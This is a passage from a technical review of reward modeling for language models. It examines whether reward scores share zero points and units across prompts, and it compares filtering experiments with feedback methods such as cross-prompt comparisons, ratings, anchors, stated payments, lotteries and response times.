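The test pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones, and averages their outside ratings. The main pool has 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset with four responses each. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% leaves 454 responses. Their average rating would be 2.83 if they were chosen at random and 3.73 if they were the highest-rated responses in the pool.

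Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They filtered the pool once by raw score and once by centred score, which is the raw score minus the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt. Two small language models wrote the reference responses.

| Reward model | Learned from | Average rating kept, raw scores | Average rating kept, centred scores | Share of selection replaced |
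|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% |

Selecting responses by raw score achieved 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection. Centring the scores within each prompt lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the 95% interval for the change was below zero for every model. Because centring keeps the order within each prompt, the whole loss comes from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. For Skywork V2, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The responses it removed had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the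 overall average fell by half the difference, or 0.33 points. This was about three quarters of the model's advantage over random selection.

The first three rows are the most relevant to comparison data. The loss for ratings fixes a zero point for each prompt, and ArmoRM and DPA were also trained on HelpSteer data. The comparison loss did not fix zero points for the other three models, yet their raw scores filtered the pool almost as well.

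### What the loss from centring means

Centring did more harm than good on HelpSteer, but the errors in the zero points could still be considerable. Centring helps by removing those errors, but it also removes real differences in quality between prompts. Suppose a reward model reproduces the ratings perfectly, with scores of 1 and 2 for two medical responses and 3 and 4 for two programs. If the reference responses average 1.5 on the medical prompt and 3.5 on the coding prompt, centring gives both pairs scores of −0.5 and 0.5. A filter that keeps two responses then takes one from each prompt, with an average rating of 3, instead of the two programs, with an average of 3.5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that no set of references isolates a pure prompt component.

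They also calculated how much better the filter could have been. If someone who knew the ratings kept each model's order within prompts but chose how many responses to take from each prompt, the average rating would rise by another 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06. So nearly all the possible improvement would come from better comparisons between prompts. Some of it could not be achieved in practice, though, because each rating came from one annotator, and choosing by the ratings also picks responses whose annotator happened to be generous.

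The loss from centring appeared at every share kept from 10% to 70%. Its size depended on the references. With six responses from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and for DPA it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Two other pools gave similar results:

- For summaries of news articles, scored by how much of the important content they included, centring lowered the average for five of the six models, though clearly for only four.
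- For IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six.

These pools differ from HelpSteer in subject, response source and quality measure, so they can't show which of these differences affects the size of the loss.

Better data selection is of little use to a developer unless it also produces a better language model. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. The two filtered sets overlapped fairly little, but the language models that judged the results preferred neither policy. Both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training probably did too little to reveal a difference.

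### How much scores vary between prompts

The between-prompt variance share is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. If prompt averages have variance τ² and responses vary around them with variance σ², the share is τ² / (τ² + σ²). A share of 0 means knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the score. If the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3 and responses vary around them with a standard deviation of 1, the share is 9/10.

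On HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two responses per prompt, the six reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64. The share for human ratings of the same responses was −0.01 (an estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true share is near it). In HelpSteer2's much larger training set, with 10,160 prompts, the share for human ratings was 0.02. By this measure, reward model scores differ greatly between prompts, while human ratings hardly differ.

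This could mean that the models' zero points are largely arbitrary, or that the annotators rated each response partly against the other response to the same prompt, in which case their ratings have no shared zero point either. The two responses' ratings are slightly negatively correlated (−0.08), which fits the second explanation. On the original HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses independently, the human share was 0.26, and eighteen reward models and language-model judges had shares of 0.45 to 0.65. Noise in single ratings lowers the human share. Correcting for it gives 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the annotators, so the models' shares may be only modestly higher. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they can't separate the effects of the different responses, raters and rating procedures in the two datasets.

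A low share also doesn't mean that a scorer is a good filter. Among nine scorers compared on HelpSteer, the one with the lowest share did not select the best responses. A share can be high because the model correctly gives lower scores to prompts whose responses are worse, or because it adds a large constant to the scores for prompts about code.

It is more informative to ask whether the prompt averages of scores and ratings move together. To prevent the same responses from entering both averages, the researchers took the scores from half of each prompt's responses and the ratings from the other half:

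| Dataset | Correlation of model scores with human judgements | Correlation of human judgements with each other |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Reddit posts | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.54 |

On HelpSteer, the models came fairly close to the human figure. On Reddit, where the number of votes a reply received served as its rating, their averages were almost useless. This may be due more to the votes than to the reward models, since votes depend heavily on how many people saw the post. Even so, the HelpSteer result may not hold for every measure of quality.

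Some errors in the zero points are directly visible. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, every released model scored responses to longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings hardly differed between long and short prompts.

### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

Released reward models differ in data, size and training method, so comparing them can't show what a fixed zero point contributes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore trained their own. Suppose a prompt has n responses with scores r_j and ratings h_j, and write e_j = r_j − h_j for the errors and ē for their mean. The average squared error splits into two terms:

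(1/n) Σj e_j² = (1/n) Σj (e_j − ē)² + ē²

Adding a constant to all the scores for the prompt doesn't change the first term or the Bradley-Terry loss. The second term is the squared difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating, and it sets the zero point for the scores.

They trained models with three versions of this loss. One used each prompt's correct average rating in the second term, one used the average rating of a different, randomly assigned prompt, and one omitted the term. The second version is a control, because it has the same extra term and the same target values but matches them to the wrong prompts. All three versions used the same base model, data, optimiser settings and five random seeds. They trained the models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested them on 1,123 others.

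| Model size | Average rating in the loss | Average rating of the top 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Correct averages improved the selection by 0.10 to 0.12 points, with every seed and at both sizes, but the models trained without the averages were the most accurate within prompts. A developer who chose among the three using a within-prompt accuracy benchmark would therefore pick the wrong one for filtering.

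A second set of runs used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the top 30% of the 378-prompt pool averaged 3.22 with correct averages, 3.16 with no averages and 3.04 with Bradley-Terry. Within prompts, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly more accurate than the model without averages, at 66.8% against 65.0%. A free zero point can't explain all of Bradley-Terry's disadvantage, because the model without averages had one too. The model without averages was trained on the size of the gap between two ratings, whereas Bradley-Terry training used only which response won, so better units may have helped. The Bradley-Terry runs were also tuned separately, and their results varied more between seeds.

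### Why free zero points still carry information

The zero points that a reward model learns for each prompt are of some use, even though the comparison loss is the same for every choice of them. In the matched runs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained the version with no averages on the HelpSteer2 pairs. Centring its scores then lowered the average rating of its selection from 3.18 to 3.02, so the levels had helped to filter even though no term in the loss referred to them. For the version with permuted averages, which had learned wrong levels, centring lowered the rating by only 0.07 points.

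The most likely explanation, given earlier, is that the network reuses rules it learned within prompts, such as a penalty for factual errors, and these also affect a prompt's average score. Two measurements fit this explanation. On HelpSteer, a response's score rises with the rating of another response to the same prompt, even after controlling for the first response's own rating. And replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", left scores clustered by original prompt but lowered the correlation between average scores and average ratings from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the response text alone is enough to produce the clustering, but the correlation with ratings seems to depend on judging the responses as answers to their prompts. However, the fixed instruction is unlike anything in normal training, which could disturb the scores in other ways.

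Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, also found that the average score a reward model gives a language model's responses to a prompt can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. They sampled 32 responses from each of five language models to each of 4,000 prompts, scored them with three Bradley-Terry reward models, and averaged each reward model's scores over the 32 responses. They then used a linear model to predict these averages from an embedding of the prompt. On new prompts, it explained 46% to 59% of the variance for one reward model, 29% to 45% for the second and 22% to 44% for the third, depending on which language model wrote the responses. It did much worse within some categories of prompt. For mathematics prompts, it explained almost none of the variance in the second reward model's averages for four of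 the five language models.

The zero points in these models therefore don't vary randomly from prompt to prompt. But errors can be as predictable as real differences in quality. If a reward model added two points to every response about Python, a linear model would easily learn to predict the extra points. Hasanaliyev and colleagues had no human ratings to distinguish such errors from real differences in quality.

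They suggest two causes for the regularity and call both speculation. Preference datasets usually have many prompts and few responses to each, which may push the network towards one scale for all prompts. Also, some kinds of response, such as refusals, may lose on almost every prompt and so act as a common low point. Pretraining could also contribute, since a language model may have learned which questions tend to get poor answers. All three would produce the same pattern in a finished model. Separating them would require varying the number of responses per prompt, removing the refusals, or changing the pretrained network while holding the comparisons fixed, and these experiments did none of that.

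### Agreement overall and agreement within prompts

A reward model can learn levels from feedback that doesn't compare responses. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used real conversations in which a user's next message showed whether the previous answer had satisfied them. A language model sorted these messages into levels, from rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the reward model learned to predict the level. They then tested it on 948 responses from other conversations, measuring how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't, across the whole set. Their model did clearly better than reward models trained on comparisons.

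The comparison favours WildReward, since nearly the same procedure labelled its training data and the test data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it more independently by including it in their HelpSteer experiment. The responses it selected averaged 3.24, within the range of the six other models, and centring lowered that average by 0.17. Training it to give scores that are comparable across prompts brought no visible advantage on this different measure of quality.

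A high correlation across a whole dataset can overstate how well a judge compares responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied GPT-5 as a judge that scores each response from 0 to 100. GPT-5 is a general language model, not a reward model trained on preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Over 5,000 prompts with four responses each, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores reduced the correlation to 0.27.

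Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within-prompt agreement therefore contributes only about √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation, and agreement about differences between prompts contributes the other 0.41. The judge picked the best of four responses 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, and achieved 21% of the possible gain in quality.

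Much of the trouble came from ties, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs, although some of these were very easy. Direct comparison improves the choice between responses to the same prompt, but it discards the score levels, which were the judge's strength.

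These results and the matched training runs show that a model can be good at judging levels or at choosing within a prompt without being good at both. The judge was good at levels but poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. The model trained without averages was the best of its group at that choice but worse at levels. Developers therefore need to measure whichever ability their intended use depends on.

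### Evidence about units

There is much less evidence about whether a one-point gap in reward means the same thing on every prompt. The filtering results depend on both units and zero points but don't separate the two effects, and centring doesn't change the units.

Calibration tests come closer, though they test only the gaps, not the zero points. A reward model is calibrated for pairs if, among all pairs where it predicts a 73% chance that people will choose a given response, they choose it 73% of the time. Peng and colleagues converted gaps into probabilities using one scaling factor and one constant for a whole benchmark, fitted on half of the pairs. On the other half, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points for WildReward and 8.8 for ArmoRM. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward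 models on a popular RLHF benchmark and found that better calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with higher accuracy. Benchmark accuracy therefore doesn't fully show whether the gaps are the right size.

A reward model can also appear calibrated on average over a whole benchmark when its units differ between tasks. Thies and colleagues explain that errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose a reward model gives a gap of one point on many medical and coding pairs, and so predicts that people will choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time. If people choose it 83% of the time on the medical pairs and 63% on the coding pairs, the average is 73% and the model passes, although the correct gaps would be 1.6 and 0.5. A developer can detect this error by testing calibration separately for each task, but those tests would not solve the problem of unequal annotator noise.

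Routing also depends on the unit, but the routing experiments don't test whether prompts share one. Hasanaliyev and colleagues send each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score minus λ times its cost, so multiplying a prompt's scores by a(x) has the same effect as dividing λ by a(x). Their router gave a better balance of score and cost than sending every prompt to one model. But they measured the benefit in the same reward model's points, so an inflated unit on a prompt would also have inflated the measured benefit. The router also did well in a second experiment, on multiple-choice questions, but there every prompt had the same unit because a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0.

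### Separately trained models

None of these studies pools scores from separately trained reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski evaluated many scorers but used only one in each filter. Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each language model, but all on scores from a single reward model. The evidence that learned zero points are useful therefore applies within one network, where the same weights score every prompt. If one model scores medical advice and another scores code, the explanation based on reused rules does not apply, because no shared weights connect the levels of their scores.

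To adapt the Poolwise test to this case, a developer could score the medical responses with one model and the programs with the other, keep the top 30% of the combined pool, and compare the ratings of that selection with the ratings of a selection made by a single model that scored everything. The ratings would have to be comparable between medicine and code, or the test would only compare one arbitrary scale with another.

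## Kinds of feedback that link prompts

Developers can ask annotators questions whose answers determine the levels and units of reward, instead of relying on those the network happens to learn. Each question must involve more than one prompt or use a standard that all prompts share.

| Feedback | What the annotator does | What it can fix | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt comparison | Chooses between responses to two different prompts | Zero point | One standard applies to both prompts, and all comparisons are equally noisy |
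| Absolute rating | Gives a single response a number | Zero point and unit | Each number means the same on every task |
| Anchor items | Also rates a few fixed responses that every group of annotators sees | Differences in zero point and unit between groups | A group's habits are the same on the anchors as on its own task |
| Willingness to pay | States an amount for getting the better of two responses | Unit | Money is worth the same on every prompt |
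| Lottery | Chooses between a certain improvement and a chance of another | Unit, and also the zero point if the lottery decides which prompt arrives | Choices follow expected utility theory |
| Response time | Chooses as usual while software times the choice | Unit | Speed reflects strength of preference in the same way on every prompt |

### Comparing responses to different prompts

In a cross-prompt comparison, the annotator sees two prompts with one response each and picks the response that serves its own prompt better. In the earlier four-response example, scores A put the good medical response at 3.0 and the program with comments at 2.5, while scores B put them at 3.0 and 4.5. Votes between responses to the same prompt fit both sets of scores. If annotators compare these two responses directly and 62% choose the medical one, it scores 0.5 higher and scores A are right. If only 18% choose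 it, it scores 1.5 lower and scores B are right. This comparison connects two components of the comparison graph, so it also determines how the other two responses score relative to these.

Connecting 10,000 separate prompts takes at least 9,999 such links. If the developer picks pairs of prompts at random, an average of about one prompt will still have no link after 46,000 comparisons. Estimates also become less precise as chains of links get longer. With 100 votes on each link, a gap of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2, and the total across nine such links has a standard error of about 0.6. Comparing every prompt's responses with the same few fixed responses keeps the chains short. A reward model can need fewer links because its shared weights let what it learns from one link apply to similar prompts.

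How well cross-prompt comparisons link prompts depends on how smoothly the reward varies from one prompt to another. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that cross-prompt annotation assumes a single reward function that gives every prompt-response pair a comparable value. This assumption is plausible when two prompts differ by one word and mean the same thing. But if the reward changes abruptly between prompts, comparing responses to two of them provides little information about the reward for a third.

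A single link doesn't correct for unequal noise. Suppose the two better responses are equally good, and so are the two weaker ones, but careful annotators judged the medical pair and hurried annotators judged the coding pair, giving fitted gaps of 2.0 and 0.5. Annotators comparing the two better responses split evenly, so those responses get the same score. The middling medical response then scores 2.0 points below them, and the plain program only 0.5 below. These scores predict that 82% of annotators would choose the plain program over the middling medical response, although the two are equally good.

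A second link, between the weaker responses, would expose the error, because annotators would split evenly there too. Bradley-Terry training can't resolve the conflict, since it assumes one noise level for all comparisons. If the four comparisons are equally common, it fits compromise gaps of 1.4 and 0.8. A model with separate noise levels could do better, provided that all comparisons between medicine and code are equally noisy. Comparing both medical responses with the same program, and both programs with the same medical response, would measure both gaps in the unit of the cross-prompt comparisons.

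In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton recommend cross-prompt comparisons for another reason: annotators label more of them correctly. They assume that an annotator picks the more valuable response with probability σ(β·Δ), where Δ is the gap in value and β here measures the annotator's skill. Two responses that one language model writes to the same prompt are often close in value. If β is 1 and the values of responses to the same prompt have a variance of 1, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average values have a variance of 3, the total variance is 4, and annotators label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

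They tested this as part of more than 12,000 training runs covering six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They judged each reward model by the quality of the response it chose from 500 candidates. Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses than those trained on 40,000 same-prompt comparisons.

To find out why, they scored ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. Cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal with the similar pairs, where same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, but made little difference with the contrasting pairs. Pairs drawn at random were about as close in score as the similar pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data often lack the diversity that would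 make cross-prompt comparisons unnecessary.

These experiments used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, so they assumed that every response can be scored on one scale and that, for a given gap in score, errors are equally likely on every prompt. People may find it much harder to compare drug advice with a program than to compare two programs, and the extra noise could cancel the gain from cross-prompt comparisons. The experiments also tested only the choice among responses to the same prompt. They show that cross-prompt data can improve the ranking within prompts, but they didn't measure whether the zero points became more accurate.

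Developers can make the judgement easier by linking only similar questions. Sun, Shen and Ton describe an earlier method of this kind, RPO, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2024. It contrasts responses to identical and similar questions, and weights each contrast by how similar the questions are. But prompts about medicine and code are then connected only through long chains of intermediate prompts, if at all.

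### Rating one response at a time

In a rating task, annotators give each response a number, such as 0 for an unhelpful response and 4 for a perfectly helpful one. If the numbers mean the same thing for every prompt, they fix both the zero point and the unit of the reward scale, and annotators never have to compare a medical response with a coding one.

One worry is that ratings might be worse than comparisons at teaching a model the order within prompts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested this with both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated two responses to a prompt, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After cleaning, this gave 7,118 pairs. The researchers trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

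| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of choice only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| The same weighted training, starting from the rating-trained model | 93.7% |

Using ratings therefore does not reduce accuracy within prompts, but ratings are coarser than comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why training on both kinds of label worked best.

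The labels for strength of preference also carry information about how much better one response is, but weighting the loss by them uses that information only indirectly. Giving a comparison a weight of 3 is like entering it in the dataset three times, and if one response always wins, the best-fitting score gap is infinite with any weight. The researchers also tried subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from the score gap inside the loss, which favors larger gaps for stronger preferences. This version scored 91.5%, no better than ignoring strength.

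A final adjustment to the weights raised the best model's accuracy to 94.1%. Its scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to 2.7, although its training had started from a model that predicted ratings from 0 to 4, because Bradley-Terry training did not hold it to that scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend rating-trained models for filtering by a fixed threshold, and Bradley-Terry models only for ranking responses to the same prompt. In the Poolwise results, however, the raw scores of Bradley-Terry models did help to filter HelpSteer. A fixed threshold is still easier to choose when a score of 4 has a stated meaning.

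A shared rating scale still doesn't guarantee a shared unit, as in the earlier case where the best response to each prompt got 10 out of 10. An ideal email sign-off and an ideal answer about ibuprofen both earn a 4, because raters are told to judge how close a response comes to what the prompt called for. That may be exactly what a developer needs to filter out poor examples, but a developer training a policy also needs to know how much the shortfall matters. Whitfill and Slocum add that the scores on such a scale aren't amounts, since a 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully a fifth as good as a 5.

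Coarser labels take annotators less effort. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model to predict a probability for each of several ratings instead of a single score, and to make the chosen response's rating likely to exceed the rejected one's. Comparisons alone don't determine whether a pair deserves ratings of 2 and 3 or 7 and 8. The method therefore also uses labels of good, normal or bad for some responses, and trains the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. Developers can mix these labels with ordinary comparisons, so not every pair needs one.

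Across four model sizes, the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by between 0.3 and 1.0 points. These gains are again mainly evidence about choosing between responses. The labels fix the zero point only roughly, because training still pushes the chosen response towards the top of its part of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom. A good response's score within the good range can therefore depend on which response it was paired with.

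### Anchor items

Ratings can also differ because different people give them. A company might hire pharmacists to rate medical responses and programmers to rate code, and one group may be stricter. Examiners have a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of a test. Their solution, called test equating, is to put some of the same questions in both versions. If one group does better on the shared questions, it is probably stronger, and any further difference in marks suggests that one version is easier.

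For reward data, the shared questions would be a few fixed prompts and responses that both groups rate. Suppose the pharmacists give two of these anchors 1 and 3, while the programmers give them 2.5 and 3.5. A two-point difference for the pharmacists corresponds to one point for the programmers, so

pharmacists' rating = 2 × (programmers' rating) − 4

A program that the programmers rate 3 would get a 2 on the pharmacists' scale. If the scales already use the same units, one anchor is enough to align their zero points. Two anchors are enough to align both the zero points and the units. With more anchors, we can test whether the conversion is linear.

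The conversion is valid only if each group rates the anchors as strictly as it rates the answers in its own field. Pharmacists who are strict about drug advice but relaxed about everything else would look lenient on general-knowledge anchors, so the correction would shift their drug-advice ratings in the wrong direction. Anchors also correct only for differences between raters, not for differences between tasks. If one person rates everything by the same instructions, there are no rater differences to correct, yet the ideal sign-off and the ideal medical answer still both get a 4.

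### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay. A labeller ranks two responses and then enters the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. If w is the amount for moving from y to y', the reward model minimises the average of

(r(x, y') − r(x, y) − w)²

This loss fixes the unit but not the zero point, because b(x) cancels. A developer could also fix the zero point by asking how much each response is worth compared with no response. This works if getting no response is equally bad on every prompt.

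Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, a policy that maximises the learned reward is the most preferred feasible policy. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the labeller whichever prompt it is spent on, and that the dollar amounts exactly match the true differences in value.

The CardinalPrefs dataset has more than 25,000 judgements of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. Five labellers made the judgements, and only one labeller judged each training item. The labellers said informally that stating an amount made each item take 6% to 10% longer. In one pair, a labeller valued the better response at 6.34 because it answered a question about data structures, while the other response was a spreadsheet error message. In another pair, both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly, and the labeller valued the more formal and informative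 one at only 0.13.

#### Stated amounts and wealth

The labellers didn't spend any money. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly. But that research concerned goods people can buy, and a labeller asked about someone else's question about a drug may have little idea what a correct answer is worth to that person.

Wealth matters too, because a rich labeller may offer $10 where a poor one offers $1, even if both care equally. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes this difference, along with any real difference in how much the labellers care. Dividing this way is safe only if the labellers see similar mixtures of prompts. Suppose one labeller sees only medical pairs and offers $10 and $30, while another sees only email sign-offs and offers 10 and 30 cents. After division,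 the two sets of amounts are identical, so the information that the medical pairs matter more is lost.

Some labellers used a variant without money, in which one reference improvement counts as 1 and the labeller values all others relative to it. The reference improvement sets the unit for differences, so it can link prompts only if it stays the same across prompts. The dataset contains both types of answer. Each item has only one label, so there is little way to check the labellers against one another. Several labellers judged a small separate set, and their agreement was about 67%.

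#### Whether the amounts can be learned

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on choices with DPO and another on stated amounts with a version of DPO that fits the size of each reward gap. On held-out data, the second model's reward gaps had 55.92% lower squared error against the stated amounts than the first model's.

Some of that difference may be due to units. Suppose the stated amounts for two improvements are 1 and 3, and DPO's gaps are 2 and 6. The relative sizes are exactly right, yet the average squared error is 5, and halving the gaps would reduce it to zero. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to have the same standard deviation as Bradley-Terry rewards, so the two sets of numbers were probably of similar size. They don't report rescaling the DPO model's gaps to fit the amounts before calculating its error. The second model also had an advantage because its training minimised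 squared error, which favours cautious predictions when labels are noisy. The result supports the claim that the amounts contain a learnable signal, but not that the relative sizes of the gaps became 56% more accurate.

A fairer test would be the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes over many pairs of responses, as proposed in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying all the predicted gaps by the same positive number doesn't change it. True gaps are unknown for real data, but stated amounts could stand in for them.

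#### Whether the policies improved

The comparison of whole policies that differed on only three prompts is the most direct test. Training on amounts favoured a policy the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and there the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.)

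These results are encouraging but probably somewhat inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising. They also tested each labeller's amounts only against that labeller's own preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that amounts from different people are comparable.

In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the true values, and training on the exact gaps between them gave a 50% higher average reward than training on choices alone. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. But real labellers make errors when they report values, and the experiment didn't measure how accurate they are, so it shows only how useful accurate amounts would be.

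The third experiment used the real amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot:

| Measure | DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
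| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if the amounts shifted effort from style to substance. The model gets about as many cases right, but more of the important ones. But the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give standard errors only for the three-prompt experiment. On Arena-Hard, the model wins 55% more often, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points.

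The strength of the KL penalty had a larger effect than the kind of feedback. Training on amounts favoured the preferred response 65% of the time with β at 0.01, 51.6% at 0.1 (the value used in the table), and 34% at 0.25. When cases were weighted by stated amount, training on amounts beat DPO by 4 to 28 points across the three settings.

### Choosing between lotteries

Lotteries can measure how much an improvement matters without using money. In the earlier example, nearly everyone notices both improvements, one of which removes a spelling mistake and the other dangerous advice. An annotator could choose between fixing the spelling for certain and a 1% chance of fixing the advice. If she is indifferent, expected utility theory implies that fixing the advice is worth 100 times as much. Seven questions, each halving the remaining range of probabilities, are enough to find her point of indifference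 to within a percentage point.

The probability at which an annotator chooses each option half the time doesn't depend on how noisy her choices are, so long as the noise doesn't favour either option. In the random-utility model, her choices split evenly when the two options have equal value, because σ(λ · 0) is ½ for every λ. Finding that probability takes more questions if the annotator is careless.

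The main risk is that people don't treat probabilities as the theory requires. If a 1% chance feels like 3% to the annotator, the lottery implies a ratio of 100 when the true ratio is about 33. Halving both chances offers a partial check. An annotator who satisfies the independence axiom should also be indifferent between a 50% chance of fixing the spelling and a 0.5% chance of fixing the advice. Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring values from lottery choices as future work, but didn't test it.

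### Timing the choices

Response times cost annotators no extra effort, because the labelling software can record them. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are nearly equal. The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology explains this by assuming that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold on one side or the other. In the version that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, the evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed d, the difference in reward. If the threshold is c, then

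P(better response chosen) = σ(2·c·d) and mean decision time = c · tanh(c·d) / d

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with λ equal to 2c, so cautious annotators, who wait for more evidence, have larger fitted gaps. The second formula supplies the information that the votes lack. Here are the careful medical annotators and hurried coding annotators from before, with equally valuable improvements and time measured in minutes:

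| | Threshold c | True gap d | Share of votes | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical pair | 1 | 1 | 88% | 46 seconds |
| Coding pair | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 4 seconds |

The log odds of the votes equal 2·c·d, which is 2.0 for the medical pair and 0.5 for the coding pair. Dividing the winner's lead in vote share by the mean time gives d/c, which is 1 for the medical pair and 4 for the coding pair. Votes alone therefore make the medical improvement look four times as large, while a method that divides by time but ignores differences in caution makes the coding improvement look four times as large. Multiplying the two quantities cancels c and leaves 2d², so d is 1 for both pairs.

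Sawarni and colleagues treat the threshold as known in their main analysis. When it is unknown, their method learns the gap divided by the threshold, d/c. This is adequate if c is the same throughout, but not if annotators are more cautious about medicine. Even using both formulas determines the gap and the threshold only relative to the amount of noise in the evidence, because doubling all three changes neither the votes nor the times.

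Response times are most useful when votes are lopsided. With c at 1, gaps of 3 and 6 produce majorities of 99.8% and 99.999%. It takes a great many votes to tell these apart, but the mean decision times are 20 and 10 seconds. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces the growth to polynomial.

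Reading time is a serious complication for text because the formulas cover only the time spent deciding. Researchers often treat the remaining time as constant for images, but in language tasks it depends on the text. If each annotator in the example also spends a minute reading and the developer does not subtract that minute, the estimated gaps become 0.66 and 0.24, and the medical improvement again looks almost three times as large.

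Response times can correct for annotators' caution, but like choice frequencies, they measure how easily people tell two responses apart. If an annotator spots a spelling mistake in two seconds but needs a minute to find the error in dangerous advice, the model estimates a stronger preference about the spelling than about the advice. Amounts and lotteries instead measure how much the difference matters to the annotator once they have seen it.

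Researchers have only recently tested response times in reward learning. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combined them with choices in systems that select which questions to ask, and found that response times were most informative where preferences were strong. Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to passively collected data and to neural networks. Their method beat training on choices alone in synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, including one on images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model can't always infer a new annotator's rewards from examples of their choices, but can if it also has their response times. Its model gives every annotator the same threshold, so it doesn't account for differences in caution.

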